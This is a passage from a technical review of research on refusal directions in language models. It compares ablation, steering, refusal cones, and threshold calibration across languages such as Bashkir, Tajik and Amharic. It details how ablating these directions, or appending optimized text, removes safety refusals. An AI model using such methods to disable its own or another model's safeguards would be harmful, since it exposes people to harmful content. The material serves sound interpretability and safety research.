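The Tajik and Bashkir directions are much weaker than the English and Belarusian ones on those targets. The Tajik direction closed more headroom than the Bashkir one on all four, even though the model refuses less often in Tajik. We would expect the reverse if a source language's baseline refusal rate determined how well its direction transfers. Translation quality may be part of the reason, since Ivanova trusted the Bashkir prompts least.

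The "good" sources also have an exception. The Belarusian direction closed only 13% of the headroom in Bashkir, a gain of nine prompts, and the interval for compliance includes the baseline. The Belarusian direction may therefore have no effect in Bashkir, while the English direction clearly has one.

### Why small headroom makes the measure unstable

When the headroom is small, a few replies can change the result a lot. One extra answered prompt adds 0.002 to $\Delta$ in English but 0.022 in Tajik. If we treat the baselines as exact, the intervals for the Tajik direction become 0.26 to 0.34 on English and −0.26 to 0.27 on Tajik. So the Tajik direction's value of 0.00 on Tajik is compatible with no effect or with a modest decrease or increase in refusals. The model could also have started answering some prompts and refusing an equal number of others, which would leave a net change of zero.

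The measure is also lopsided, because it cannot exceed 1 but can fall well below −1 when the baseline is high. If a model answers 99 of 100 prompts at baseline and then refuses one more, $\Delta$ is −1. The lowest possible value is about −7.3 in Bashkir and −0.05 in English. Averaging $\Delta$ over targets would therefore give most of the weight to the languages where it is least reliable.

However, the value of −1.30 for Bashkir on itself reflects a real effect. Ablating the Bashkir direction raised refusals in Bashkir from 69 to 159, and the interval for compliance ends at 76%, well below the baseline of 88%. Ablating the same direction raised refusals in Tajik from 46 to 88. Ivanova groups these values with the near-zero ones and describes the directions as having no measurable effect on each other or on themselves. But more than doubling refusals in Bashkir is a substantial effect, and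 ablating a refusal direction should reduce refusals, not increase them.

We don't know why this happened. The Bashkir direction may carry something the model needs to understand or write Bashkir, so that removing it makes the model say it can't help. That could explain why refusals fell in Belarusian but rose in Bashkir and Tajik, if the model handles Belarusian well enough to work without what was removed. Harmless prompts would be a good test, because a loss of understanding should make the model refuse those more often too.

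Scoring errors are another danger when headroom is small. In the audit by Aziz and colleagues, the judge mislabeled 32 of 473 non-refusals (6.8%) as refusals. A scorer with that error rate would find about 39 refusals among 572 Tajik replies even if the model had refused nothing, and WildGuard found 46. These were probably not random errors, because only five remained after the English direction was ablated. If WildGuard often mistook ordinary Tajik replies for refusals, it should have kept doing so. But some of the 46 may have been evasive or confused replies rather than refusals of harmful requests.

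### Adding the English direction

Adding the refusal direction can only turn answers into refusals, so it can have the most effect in languages where the model already complies most often, which is where ablation can have the least. Ivanova added the English direction while the model processed harmful prompts, and compliance fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

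Ivanova describes the effect in Bashkir and Tajik as limited, and it is weaker than in Belarusian. Still, the model came to refuse more than half of the prompts it had answered, about 270 in each language. The ablation results depend on only 69 and 46 prompts, so this is better evidence that the English direction affects refusal in these languages. It supports the first half of claim 4. The second half remains untested because she reports no refusal rates for the harmless test prompts, although she had translated them too.

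She also did not add the Bashkir or Tajik directions. Adding them would have been the natural way to test whether they control refusal in their own languages, because the model answers more than 500 of the 572 prompts in those languages, which leaves plenty of room for refusals to increase.

### Directions at other layers

The English and Belarusian directions come from layer 30. When Ivanova compared directions across all layers and token positions, the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. She suggests that the model encodes a refusal signal in these languages too, but at a different depth.

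This is possible, but so far the evidence is only geometric. A search across many layers and positions for the highest cosine will find some peak, and she reports no intervention with directions taken from those layers. The ablation results also limit what a difference in depth could explain. Ablating the English direction from layer 30 removed 81% of the refusals in Bashkir, so that direction matters for Bashkir refusals regardless of which layer has the strongest Bashkir signal.

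Ivanova lists the use of a single model, the small number of languages and the machine translations as limitations. Another limitation is that the intervals come from resampling the labels of replies the model had already produced, so they don't reflect WildGuard's errors or how much a direction would change if she extracted it again from different prompts. For Tajik and Bashkir, which have few refused prompts to extract from, the error from the choice of prompts could be larger than the sampling error the intervals measure.

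## Testing whether refusal has more than one dimension

Suppose a model scores every prompt $s_1$ and $s_2$ along two perpendicular directions in the residual stream, and refuses when $s_1 + s_2 > 1$. Harmful English prompts score $(0.7, 0.6)$. Ablating the first direction leaves a total of 0.6 and ablating the second leaves 0.7, so the model stops refusing either way. In another language, harmful prompts score $(1.2, 0.1)$. Ablating the first direction leaves 0.1 and ends refusal, but ablating the second leaves 1.2, so the model still refuses.

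A researcher who tests the first direction will find that it controls refusal in both languages and may call it universal, while one who tests the second will find that it works only in English. Both findings are correct, but neither researcher could have learned from the English result that the other direction exists.

Difference in means makes the second score even harder to notice. If harmless prompts score $(0, 0)$, the English difference in means is $(0.7, 0.6)$, a mixture of both directions. Ablating it from $(1.2, 0.1)$ leaves about $(0.46, -0.54)$, which adds up to −0.08. The English direction would therefore transfer perfectly to a language that relies almost entirely on one of the two directions, so we can't infer how many directions there are from PolyRefuse's transfer results.

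### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues replaced the difference in means with an automated search. The search rewards a direction if ablating it makes the model answer harmful prompts, if adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and if ablating it leaves the answers to harmless prompts unchanged. The group then extended the search from single directions to whole sets of them. A refusal cone of dimension $N$ is the set

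$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors and every direction in the set affects refusal in the ways just described.

The two-score model shows why the mixtures must be non-negative. The direction $(1, -1)$ raises one score as much as it lowers the other, so adding it leaves the total unchanged. Ablating any non-negative mixture of the two directions ends refusal in English, so these mixtures form a two-dimensional cone. In the other language, ablation works for every mixture within 82 degrees of the first direction and fails only for the last 8 degrees. Most directions drawn at random from the English cone would therefore transfer, and a random sample could easily miss the few that don't.

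The group ran the search on seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and tested 256 directions sampled from each cone. They report finding cones of up to five dimensions in every model. But the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as its dimension grew, and sooner in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell sharply when the cone reached five dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams have more room for perpendicular directions (5,120 dimensions in the 14B model, against 1,536 in the 1.5B one).

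Adding nearly any of the sampled directions made the Qwen models refuse harmless prompts, even in cones where many directions failed under ablation. Inducing refusal seems to be easy, so a count of dimensions based on addition alone would probably be too high.

The search also found single directions with fewer side effects than the difference in means. The drop in TruthfulQA score shrank from 8.3 points to 4.4 in Gemma 2 9B and from 4.1 to 1.8 in Llama-3 8B. Some improvement was expected because the search favored small side effects, but the new directions also affected refusal about as much as the difference in means did. Part of the difference in means therefore seems unnecessary for controlling refusal.

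All of this evidence is in English. The harmful prompts came from SALAD-Bench, which combines many sources, and the group left out the multilingual one.

### Several directions can affect one decision

Refusal can depend on fewer than five separate numbers even when the cone has five dimensions. In the two-score model, for example, two directions affect refusal, but refusal depends only on the total. Ablating the direction $(1, 1)$, along which the total varies, would end refusal in every language.

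More generally, suppose a model refuses when $w^\top h$ exceeds a threshold, where $h$ is the activation and $w$ is a single unit vector. Ablating a unit vector $b$ lowers this score by

$$(b^\top h)(b^\top w)$$

so any direction that overlaps enough with both $h$ and $w$ can stop refusal. As many as $N$ perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $w$. In the simplest case, where the activation lies along $w$, ablating one of them removes $1/N$ of the score, which is half for two directions and a fifth for five. That will stop refusal only if the prompt was close enough to the threshold. We would therefore expect the weakest directions to fail more often in larger cones, as they did. Real models may not have a single $w$, but the existence of cones doesn't rule it out.

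Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026; not the group behind PolyRefuse) tested how many directions a researcher needs to control refusal, which is a separate question from how many can control it. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, they extracted subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and checked whether each increase improved control. For refusal of harmful prompts, one dimension was nearly as good as five.

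They also report that several extraction methods produced directions that worked, and conclude that distinct directions can control refusal about equally well. The evidence for this is stronger in Qwen than in Llama. Two of their methods, k-means and singular value decomposition, keep the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so with one dimension they would often return nearly the same direction. The third, principal component analysis, subtracts that average first. It controlled refusal effectively in Qwen but not in Llama.

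By contrast, when the model refused because it had been instructed to turn down every request, even five dimensions did not give reliable control. Ablation left most of these refusals in place in Llama and made Qwen's replies less coherent. The safety subspaces also had little effect on instructed refusals of harmless prompts. However, Wang, Miehling and colleagues extracted the directions for instructed refusal from the last token of complete replies. Activations there may reflect having just written a refusal more than deciding to write one, which could partly explain why ablation failed.

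### Representational independence

Two directions that are perpendicular at one layer can still affect each other, because later layers compute new activations from everything in the residual stream. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. They then ablated one direction at a time and measured the cosine between the other direction and the activations of 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

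The group therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$ considered,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\lambda}, \mu)$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation and $\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mu}$ is the activation when $\mu$ has been ablated throughout the model. In other words, ablating one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other.

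The group still found several refusal directions when its search penalized such changes. Each was approximately independent of the difference in means and of all the directions found before it. Ablating any of them had a much larger effect than ablating a random vector, but the effect shrank with each new direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more stopped more than ablating the difference in means did. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

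The group concludes that several independent mechanisms produce refusal, but the results fit a single decision with several separate inputs at least as well as several separate decisions. The two directions in the two-score model are also representationally independent, since ablating one leaves the other score unchanged, but the model adds the scores to make a single decision. That model would also show the gain from ablating several directions. For a harmful prompt that scores $(1.2, 1.1)$, ablating either direction alone leaves a total high enough for the model to refuse, while ablating both ends refusal.

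If refusal depended on several inputs, claim 5 would be false, because something besides the one direction would control it. This would also matter for multilingual models, because each language could rely on the inputs to a different degree.

The number of independent directions should not be taken as a count of the inputs. Results varied so much between runs that the group trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best, so another run might well find a different set.

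### Directions the model may not normally use

A search that rewards changes in behavior may find a direction that works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in activation patching, where researchers copy part of an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another. A direction can combine two unrelated parts, one that differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, and one that could affect the output but normally stays the same. Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the first part to change the second, which activates the dormant pathway.

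The same thing could happen under ablation. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation tracks harm but influences nothing later in the model, and the second influences refusal but is zero for every ordinary prompt. If a harmful prompt has the activation $(2, 0)$, ablating the direction $(1, 1)$ subtracts $(1, 1)$ and leaves $(1, -1)$. The second coordinate now has an abnormal value, which may be enough to stop refusal. Adding the direction would raise the second coordinate and might cause refusal. The direction could therefore pass both tests even though neither coordinate causes the model's ordinary refusals.

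Makelov and colleagues found the problem in the hidden layers of multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They argue that the residual stream, where the refusal searches took place, is less prone to it. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

In the patching experiments of *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that copying a learned direction often changed a model's output more than copying the entire activation did. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the training objective so that it no longer rewarded ever larger effects. The search for refusal cones rewards large effects in a similar way,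 so the strength of a direction it finds may be a poor guide to how much that direction matters when nobody is intervening.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many geometrically different steering vectors had the same effect on behavior in two models. It concludes that behavior alone cannot establish which direction represents a concept.

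Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether a model's input could change how strongly its activations express one of their independent directions. They optimized text to reduce this expression when appended to harmful prompts. The text did reduce it, and the model answered 36% of the prompts, about the same share as when they ablated the direction.

This is useful evidence, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The text was also optimized to produce an agreeable reply, so it may have ended some refusals in other ways. Artificial text can also produce activations that ordinary prompts never do. Stronger evidence would show that natural differences along the direction predict which harmful prompts the model refuses, after accounting for the difference in means.

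The search may also have missed directions. It needed target replies, which the group generated by ablating or adding the difference in means. Every direction it found was therefore another way of producing the behavior that the difference in means already produces. The group acknowledges that using the same target replies for every direction may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

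### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues looked for more dimensions by varying what the model refuses across 11 categories. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. There are four more categories, one each for requests that treat the model as a person, need abilities it lacks, leave out necessary information and have no definite answer. The last covers harmless requests that sound dangerous, which models sometimes refuse by mistake.

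The group computed a direction for each category as the difference in means between 32 prompts of that kind and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly parallel (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and for mistaken refusals were almost perpendicular (−0.06).

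These differences are more than noise. When the group drew new samples of prompts from the same category, the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. Some categories contain only about 50 prompts, so the samples must have overlapped, which makes these figures somewhat too high. Still, resampling provides a proper baseline and would be just as useful for comparing languages.

Although the directions differ, adding any of them had much the same effect. The paper describes refusal under steering as a single control knob, which makes models refuse more harmful and harmless prompts together. The following table gives the share of harmful and then of harmless prompts that Gemma refused at three strengths:

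| Direction added | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 97% |
| Incomplete request | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |
| Help with crimes | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

At the highest strength, the directions look alike because the model refuses nearly everything. At strength 30, Gemma refused 91% to 99% of the harmful prompts whichever of the 11 directions the group added, but 38% to 82% of the harmless ones. Some of the variation on harmless prompts may arise only because some directions need less strength than others. The group acknowledges in an appendix that the directions behave almost identically only as strength becomes high, and that they remain distinguishable at moderate strength. So the results do not establish that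 the directions are interchangeable.

The directions differ most clearly in the reasons given for refusing. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced classified refusals that all cited what it is or cannot do, while the direction for unqualified advice produced only ones that cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where the first direction produced more safety reasons than any other kind. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that directions from the two types of refusal both generally raise refusal rates but lead to different explanations. Counting only refusals would also miss such differences between languages.

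Ablation gives better evidence of separate components. Joad and colleagues ablated one safety direction in Gemma, then tested the model on 47 prompts from each category that it had refused before ablation. The model no longer refused any prompts involving hate speech, help with crimes or inappropriate topics. But it still refused 45% of requests that treated it as a person, 45% of those that needed abilities it lacks, 45% of those with no determinate answer and 34% of incomplete requests.

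The group also ablated each of the 11 directions on a common set of refused prompts. In Gemma, no single ablation ended more than 14% of the refusals. Ablating the direction for general safety prompts, which came from the WildGuardMix dataset, ended only 2.5% of refusals in the safety and content-policy categories. But ablating a direction from a different selection of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the same dataset ended 96% of them.

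The reason for this large difference isn't clear, but it can't be the kind of refusal, because both directions came from safety prompts. In Qwen-7B, directions from prompts pooled across all 11 categories ended between 17% and 64% of refusals, depending on which prompts were sampled. Results could vary in the same way in multilingual studies that extract each language's direction from a single sample. When a language's direction fails, another sample from that language might have worked.

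To see what the categories have in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They then compared the top 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 features at each of three layers. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of them. The paper describes a shared core of refusal features, plus others specific to certain categories, such as requests to transcribe audio or to predict exact future events. On this account, the 11 directions combine largely the same features in different proportions.

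The overlap may be partly an artifact. Only a small share of the features is active at any one token, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Most categories also drew their harmless prompts from the same pool. A shared feature also may not represent the same thing in every category. GPT-4, which labeled the features, described one of them as harmful public communications when given examples from all the data, but as requests for an unsupported format when given only requests beyond the model's abilities. The steering results depend less on long lists, since adding only a category's top ten features raised refusal, and random features had a much weaker effect.

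The number of dimensions may also depend on the model's training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) presents evidence that training on refusals that mostly begin the same way can make their representation nearly one-dimensional. If so, the number found in one model may not hold for another. It may also differ between languages in the same model if the training data contain varied refusals in English but only a few stock phrases in other languages.

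Counts of refusal dimensions also depend on the kind of refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that explaining 80% of the variance in activations takes substantially more components for harmless prompts refused by mistake than for refused harmful prompts. But this measures how widely the activations spread, and much of that spread may have no effect on refusal.

### An English cone in other languages

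*Minionese* extends the idea of a refusal cone to 18 languages, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. It starts from the English refusal direction and fits up to five perpendicular basis directions. The search uses stored activations and never intervenes on the model. It looks for directions along which harmful and harmless English prompts are far apart, with an additional reward for separating them in other languages. The paper calls this separation the direction's margin.

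| | Qwen2.5-7B | Aya-Expanse-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First direction, English | 9.7 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| First direction, other languages | 5.3 | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| Second direction, other languages | −0.9 | −0.4 | near zero or negative |

In other languages, the first direction keeps 55% of its English margin in Qwen, 62% in Aya and 27% in Llama. All the later directions have average margins near or below zero. The paper concludes from this that refusal is effectively one-dimensional across languages, and that the later directions belong to refusal mechanisms for particular groups of languages. In Aya, for example, the second direction has negative margins for Japanese and Korean.

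Much of this result may follow from how the paper built the cone. If the margin is the gap between the average projections of harmful and harmless prompts, then for language $\ell$ and direction $b$ it equals $b^\top r_\ell$, where $r_\ell$ is that language's difference in means. Suppose

$$r_{\text{English}} = (10, 0, 0), \qquad r_{\text{Korean}} = (6, -1, 3)$$

If the first basis direction is $(1, 0, 0)$, parallel to the English difference, it has a margin of 10 in English and 6 in Korean. Every perpendicular direction has a margin of zero in English, and the second direction, $(0, 1, 0)$, has a margin of −1 in Korean. We get one strong direction followed by weak ones without learning anything about what makes the model refuse.

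The result also depends on which language the search starts from. If it started from the Korean difference, with the same two vectors, the Korean margin would be zero along every later direction, while the English margin would be about 4.7 along one of them. English would then appear to have a dimension that Korean lacks.

In the actual study, the zeros need not be exact, because the search could move the first direction away from its starting point, which came from a contrast between refused and answered prompts rather than harmful and harmless ones. The reward for other languages also favored finding any large component that those languages share but English lacks. The small margins are therefore modest evidence that no such component exists. The negative signs mean less, because reversing a direction turns a margin of −0.9 into 0.9.

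A larger problem is that margins measure how well a direction separates harmful from harmless prompts, not the effect of removing it. Ablation also removes whatever the two kinds of prompts have in common along that direction, which the margin leaves out. In Ivanova's experiment, the English direction was almost perpendicular to the Bashkir direction, so its margin in Bashkir should have been near zero, yet ablating it ended most of the Bashkir refusals.

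In the lowest-resource languages in *Minionese*, even the first direction has margins near zero in all three models. *Minionese* infers that the models fail to represent harm in these languages, and that developers should repair the detection of harm instead of working on the refusal direction. But the margin along the English direction would also be near zero if the models represented harm along a different direction. The poor accuracy of the study's classifiers in Yoruba and Zulu is better evidence that the models fail to represent harm, since a classifier could use any direction.

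The paper describes its evidence about mechanisms as correlational and leaves causal tests to future work. Wollschläger and colleagues did intervene, but only in English. Neither study ablated the later directions of an English cone while a model answered prompts in another language. That experiment would expose the difference in the two-score model, where ablating the second direction ends refusal in English but not in the other language. Researchers would need to repeat it with cones from several searches and several starting languages, since a single direction can fail to transfer just because of the prompts used to find it.

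## Testing for language-specific thresholds and nonlinear structure

Two languages can share exactly the same refusal direction and still differ in how far along it a prompt must lie before the model refuses. Cosine similarity can't reveal this difference because it compares only directions. Ablation can't either, because it moves every prompt to the same position along the direction.

### Measuring from a reference point

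Ablation treats zero as the point where a model has no tendency to refuse. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that zero has no such meaning, since typical activations often lie far from it. They choose a reference point $h_0$ and measure position from there:

$$\alpha(h) = \frac{r^\top (h - h_0)}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

This function is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. If $h_0$ is the average harmless activation and $r$ is the difference in means, the score is 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful average.

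In the first section's two-dimensional example, ablation pushed the harmful prompt at $(4, 7)$ past the harmless average. Ablation lowers the prompt's score on this scale from 1.04 to −0.56, while an affine intervention can set it to exactly 0.

Marshall and colleagues compared the methods on ten open models, using harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The effect of adding a given amount of the direction depended on the prompt, because harmful prompts started further along it. Harmful and harmless prompts had more similar refusal rates when the researchers set the score to a fixed value.

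The most striking evidence comes from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model. Ablation made it produce strings of random characters, while an affine intervention left its text coherent. Zero was evidently a poor reference point for this model, though using zero seems to do less damage in the transformers from earlier sections, which could usually still write after ablation.

Even the affine version did not control refusal completely. In Llama-3 8B, scores of −0.5 and 1.5 worked better than 0 and 1. The group suggests that the extracted vectors may be flawed, or that a linear method can't fully erase refusal. The group did not compare languages.

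### One direction, different reference points

Let $b_\ell$ be the average harmless activation in language $\ell$, and suppose that a model refuses in every language when $\hat r^\top h > \tau$. We can rewrite this condition as

$$\hat r^\top (h - b_\ell) > \tau - \hat r^\top b_\ell$$

The left side is how far a prompt lies beyond the harmless prompts in its language, and the right side is how far it must lie beyond them for the model to refuse. The required distance depends on the language, even though the model has only one threshold.

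Here are some invented scores along a shared direction, for a model that refuses above 5:

| | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | all |
| Language B | −3, −2, −1 | 3, 4, 5 | none |
| Language C | 1, 2, 3 | 3.5, 4, 4.5 | none |

Harmful and harmless prompts separate perfectly in all three languages. English and language B also have the same difference in means. Yet the threshold catches every harmful prompt in English and none in the other two languages. A threshold of 1 would work in language B but would make the model refuse two of the three harmless English prompts.

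Adding 4 to every score in language B gives the English scores, but any shift above 2 and up to 6 would work. In language C, the shift must be above 1.5 and no more than 2, or the model will either miss a harmful prompt or refuse a harmless one. So even when the scores separate harmful and harmless prompts perfectly, the range of shifts that would repair refusal can be wide or narrow. Real languages may resemble C more than B. In Sarvam-30B, for instance, Kompella and Mahajan report that the harm axis has a length of 37.4 in English but only 22 to 25 in Indic languages.

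### Harm scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues looked for this pattern in real models. They sorted their 23 languages by share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text. The ten high-resource languages each have more than 1%, the seven medium-resource ones have 0.1% to 1%, and the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) have less than 0.1%. The table gives refusal rates for harmful prompts and then for harmless ones:

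| | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% / 0.9% | 74.4% / 2.5% | 28.8% / 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% / 1.7% | 92.5% / 1.6% | 70.3% / 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% / 0.6% | 69.8% / 1.1% | 32.5% / 5.9% |

On average across the models, refusal of harmful prompts falls from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. The models may fail to detect harm in low-resource languages, or they may detect it but not refuse. To find out which, the group scored every prompt along the direction it had pooled from the high-resource languages.

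In most of these languages, a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. This probability is called AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation), and even the lowest values were far above chance. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse. The group describes this drop mainly for harmful prompts. If the scores of harmless prompts dropped less, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts narrowed, as in language C.

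If low scores cause the failures, raising them should restore refusal, and low-resource languages should need a larger increase. The group added the pooled direction to Qwen in steps, up to three times the direction's length. Refusal of harmful prompts rose in low-resource languages and peaked at a larger addition than in high-resource ones. This supports the explanation, but the experiment used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the direction could be added before Qwen began to refuse harmless ones.

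### Moving the threshold

If the direction is shared and only the threshold is wrong, a few examples in the target language should be enough to correct the threshold. Aziz and colleagues kept the pooled direction fixed and used a few labeled prompts to choose a new threshold for classifying prompts as harmful or harmless. One or two prompts of each kind often clearly improved classification. With so few examples, a direction computed from the target language alone usually did worse.

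They then replaced the single direction with ten, computing a difference in means for each high-resource language. They projected activations onto the space spanned by these vectors and trained a linear classifier there. Averaged over models and numbers of target-language examples, this raised the F1 score in low-resource languages from 0.776 to 0.810, a small gain over the single direction. (F1 is high only if a classifier catches most harmful prompts and flags few harmless ones.)

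Finally, the group used the classifier to control steering. When it labeled a prompt harmful, the method added the pooled direction, and otherwise it ablated that direction. The next table gives selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, averaged over the six low-resource languages:

| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
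| Classifier trained on high-resource languages | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Same, plus 32 target-language prompts of each kind | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

With the target-language examples, refusal rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on harmful prompts but only from 9.9% to 12.7% on harmless ones. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed. Two existing steering methods given the same data did much worse. CAST had a selectivity of 33.6, about the same as no intervention, and AdaSteer had 6.8.

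These gains show that miscalibration is part of the problem, but each language may not need its own threshold. When the group trained the classifier on examples from one low-resource language and tested it on the others, Gemma's average F1 was 0.908, compared with 0.912 when tested on the same language. Qwen's scores were 0.792 and 0.843. Only Llama had a large gap, with scores of 0.628 and 0.804. Gemma may therefore need one correction for low-resource languages in general, while Llama needs different corrections for different languages.

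The classifier may also owe some of its success to differences in style between Alpaca and the harmful collections. In Gemma, it also did well on harmful prompts from two other benchmarks, MultiJail and IndoSafety. But the group again used Alpaca prompts as the harmless examples, so a classifier that flagged anything unlike Alpaca could have done well too.

### Harmful prompts that the model answers after addition

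Moving the threshold can't fix a failure that remains after the direction has been added. Aziz and colleagues therefore divided the harmful prompts that the models still didn't refuse into those the classifier had labeled harmless and those it had labeled harmful, for which the method had added the direction. The second group made up 67.8% of the remaining failures in Qwen, 50.3% in Llama and 6.3% in Gemma.

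These percentages depend on how many mistakes the classifier made, so they are not the best measure of whether the direction is sufficient for refusal. For that, we can take only the prompts that received the addition and ask how many the model still did not refuse:

| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that received the addition | 84.5% | 90.6% | 67.9% |
| Of these, not refused | 30% | 0.7% | 39% |

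By this measure, addition fails more often in Llama than in Qwen, and it almost always works in Gemma. Qwen's worst language is Amharic, where the classifier correctly labeled 83.6% of the harmful prompts, but Qwen still did not refuse 62% of those.

The IndoSafety results do not rely on the classifier. Adding the direction to every harmful prompt in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages raised refusal from 6% to 71.5% in Qwen, from 15% to 93% in Gemma and from 16% to 62% in Llama. The effect is clearly large, but more than a quarter of the prompts in Qwen and more than a third in Llama still produced no refusal.

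Adding the English refusal direction also failed to produce reliable refusal in other studies. When Ivanova added it to Qwen2.5-14B, the model still answered about two-fifths of the harmful prompts in Bashkir and Tajik. Wang and colleagues found that adding it to Gemma-2-9B lowered compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

A different amount of the direction might still have worked. Aziz and colleagues set the amount from scores in high-resource languages and used it unchanged in every low-resource language, although their own experiment had shown that such languages need more. Wang and colleagues never added more than one multiple of their vector. Scoring may also have contributed, since Aziz and colleagues' judge counts a garbled reply as compliance. If adding a large amount of the direction made Qwen incoherent in Amharic, its replies would be scored as failures to refuse.

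Qwen's behavior before any intervention is another reason to doubt that a threshold is the whole explanation. If the model refused whenever the pooled score passed some threshold, it should refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones wherever the score separates them. But in Amharic it refused 4.4% of the harmful prompts and 5.4% of the harmless ones, so its few refusals there must depend mostly on something else.

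### Three explanations of the low-resource gap

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to weak separation, meaning that harmful and harmless prompts overlap more outside English. Aziz and colleagues attribute much of it to calibration, meaning that the harm signal is present but too low to trigger refusal. *Minionese* gives different explanations for different languages. In its third tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), classifiers detect harm well even where models often comply. The paper calls this subthreshold activation, which is close to the calibration account. For Yoruba and Zulu, in the fourth and lowest tier, classifier accuracy falls towards chance in late layers, and the paper concludes that the harm signal is lost.

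*Minionese* also sorts failures by whether the harm signal, the refusal signal or both are weak. Both are weak in most languages and layers. It never finds a strong harm signal with a suppressed refusal signal, which counts somewhat against a pure calibration account. But the sorting relies on a refusal threshold fixed at 0.95 rather than estimated from the point at which each model starts to refuse.

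The first two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because neither the silhouette score nor AUC measures whether a prompt lies above the model's threshold. Llama answers most harmful Yoruba prompts despite their high silhouette score, possibly because harmful and harmless prompts both lie below the threshold, as in language B.

The disagreement about whether the harm signal survives is harder to resolve. It may depend on the harmless prompts. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained linear classifiers on English activations and tested them on translations into nine languages. In the easy condition, the prompts came from AdvBench and Alpaca. In the hard condition, they came from XSTest, which contrasts unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. A classifier that used only prompt length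 had an AUC of 0.69 in the easy condition and 0.53 in the hard one. Results for Qwen2.5-7B included:

| Language | AUC, easy | AUC, hard |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Aya-Expanse-8B showed nearly the same pattern. Balani and Panda conclude that Aziz and colleagues' high AUCs don't show an intact representation of harm, because the harmless prompts were too easy to recognize. They add that a recalibrated threshold could still improve refusal, even with a weak signal.

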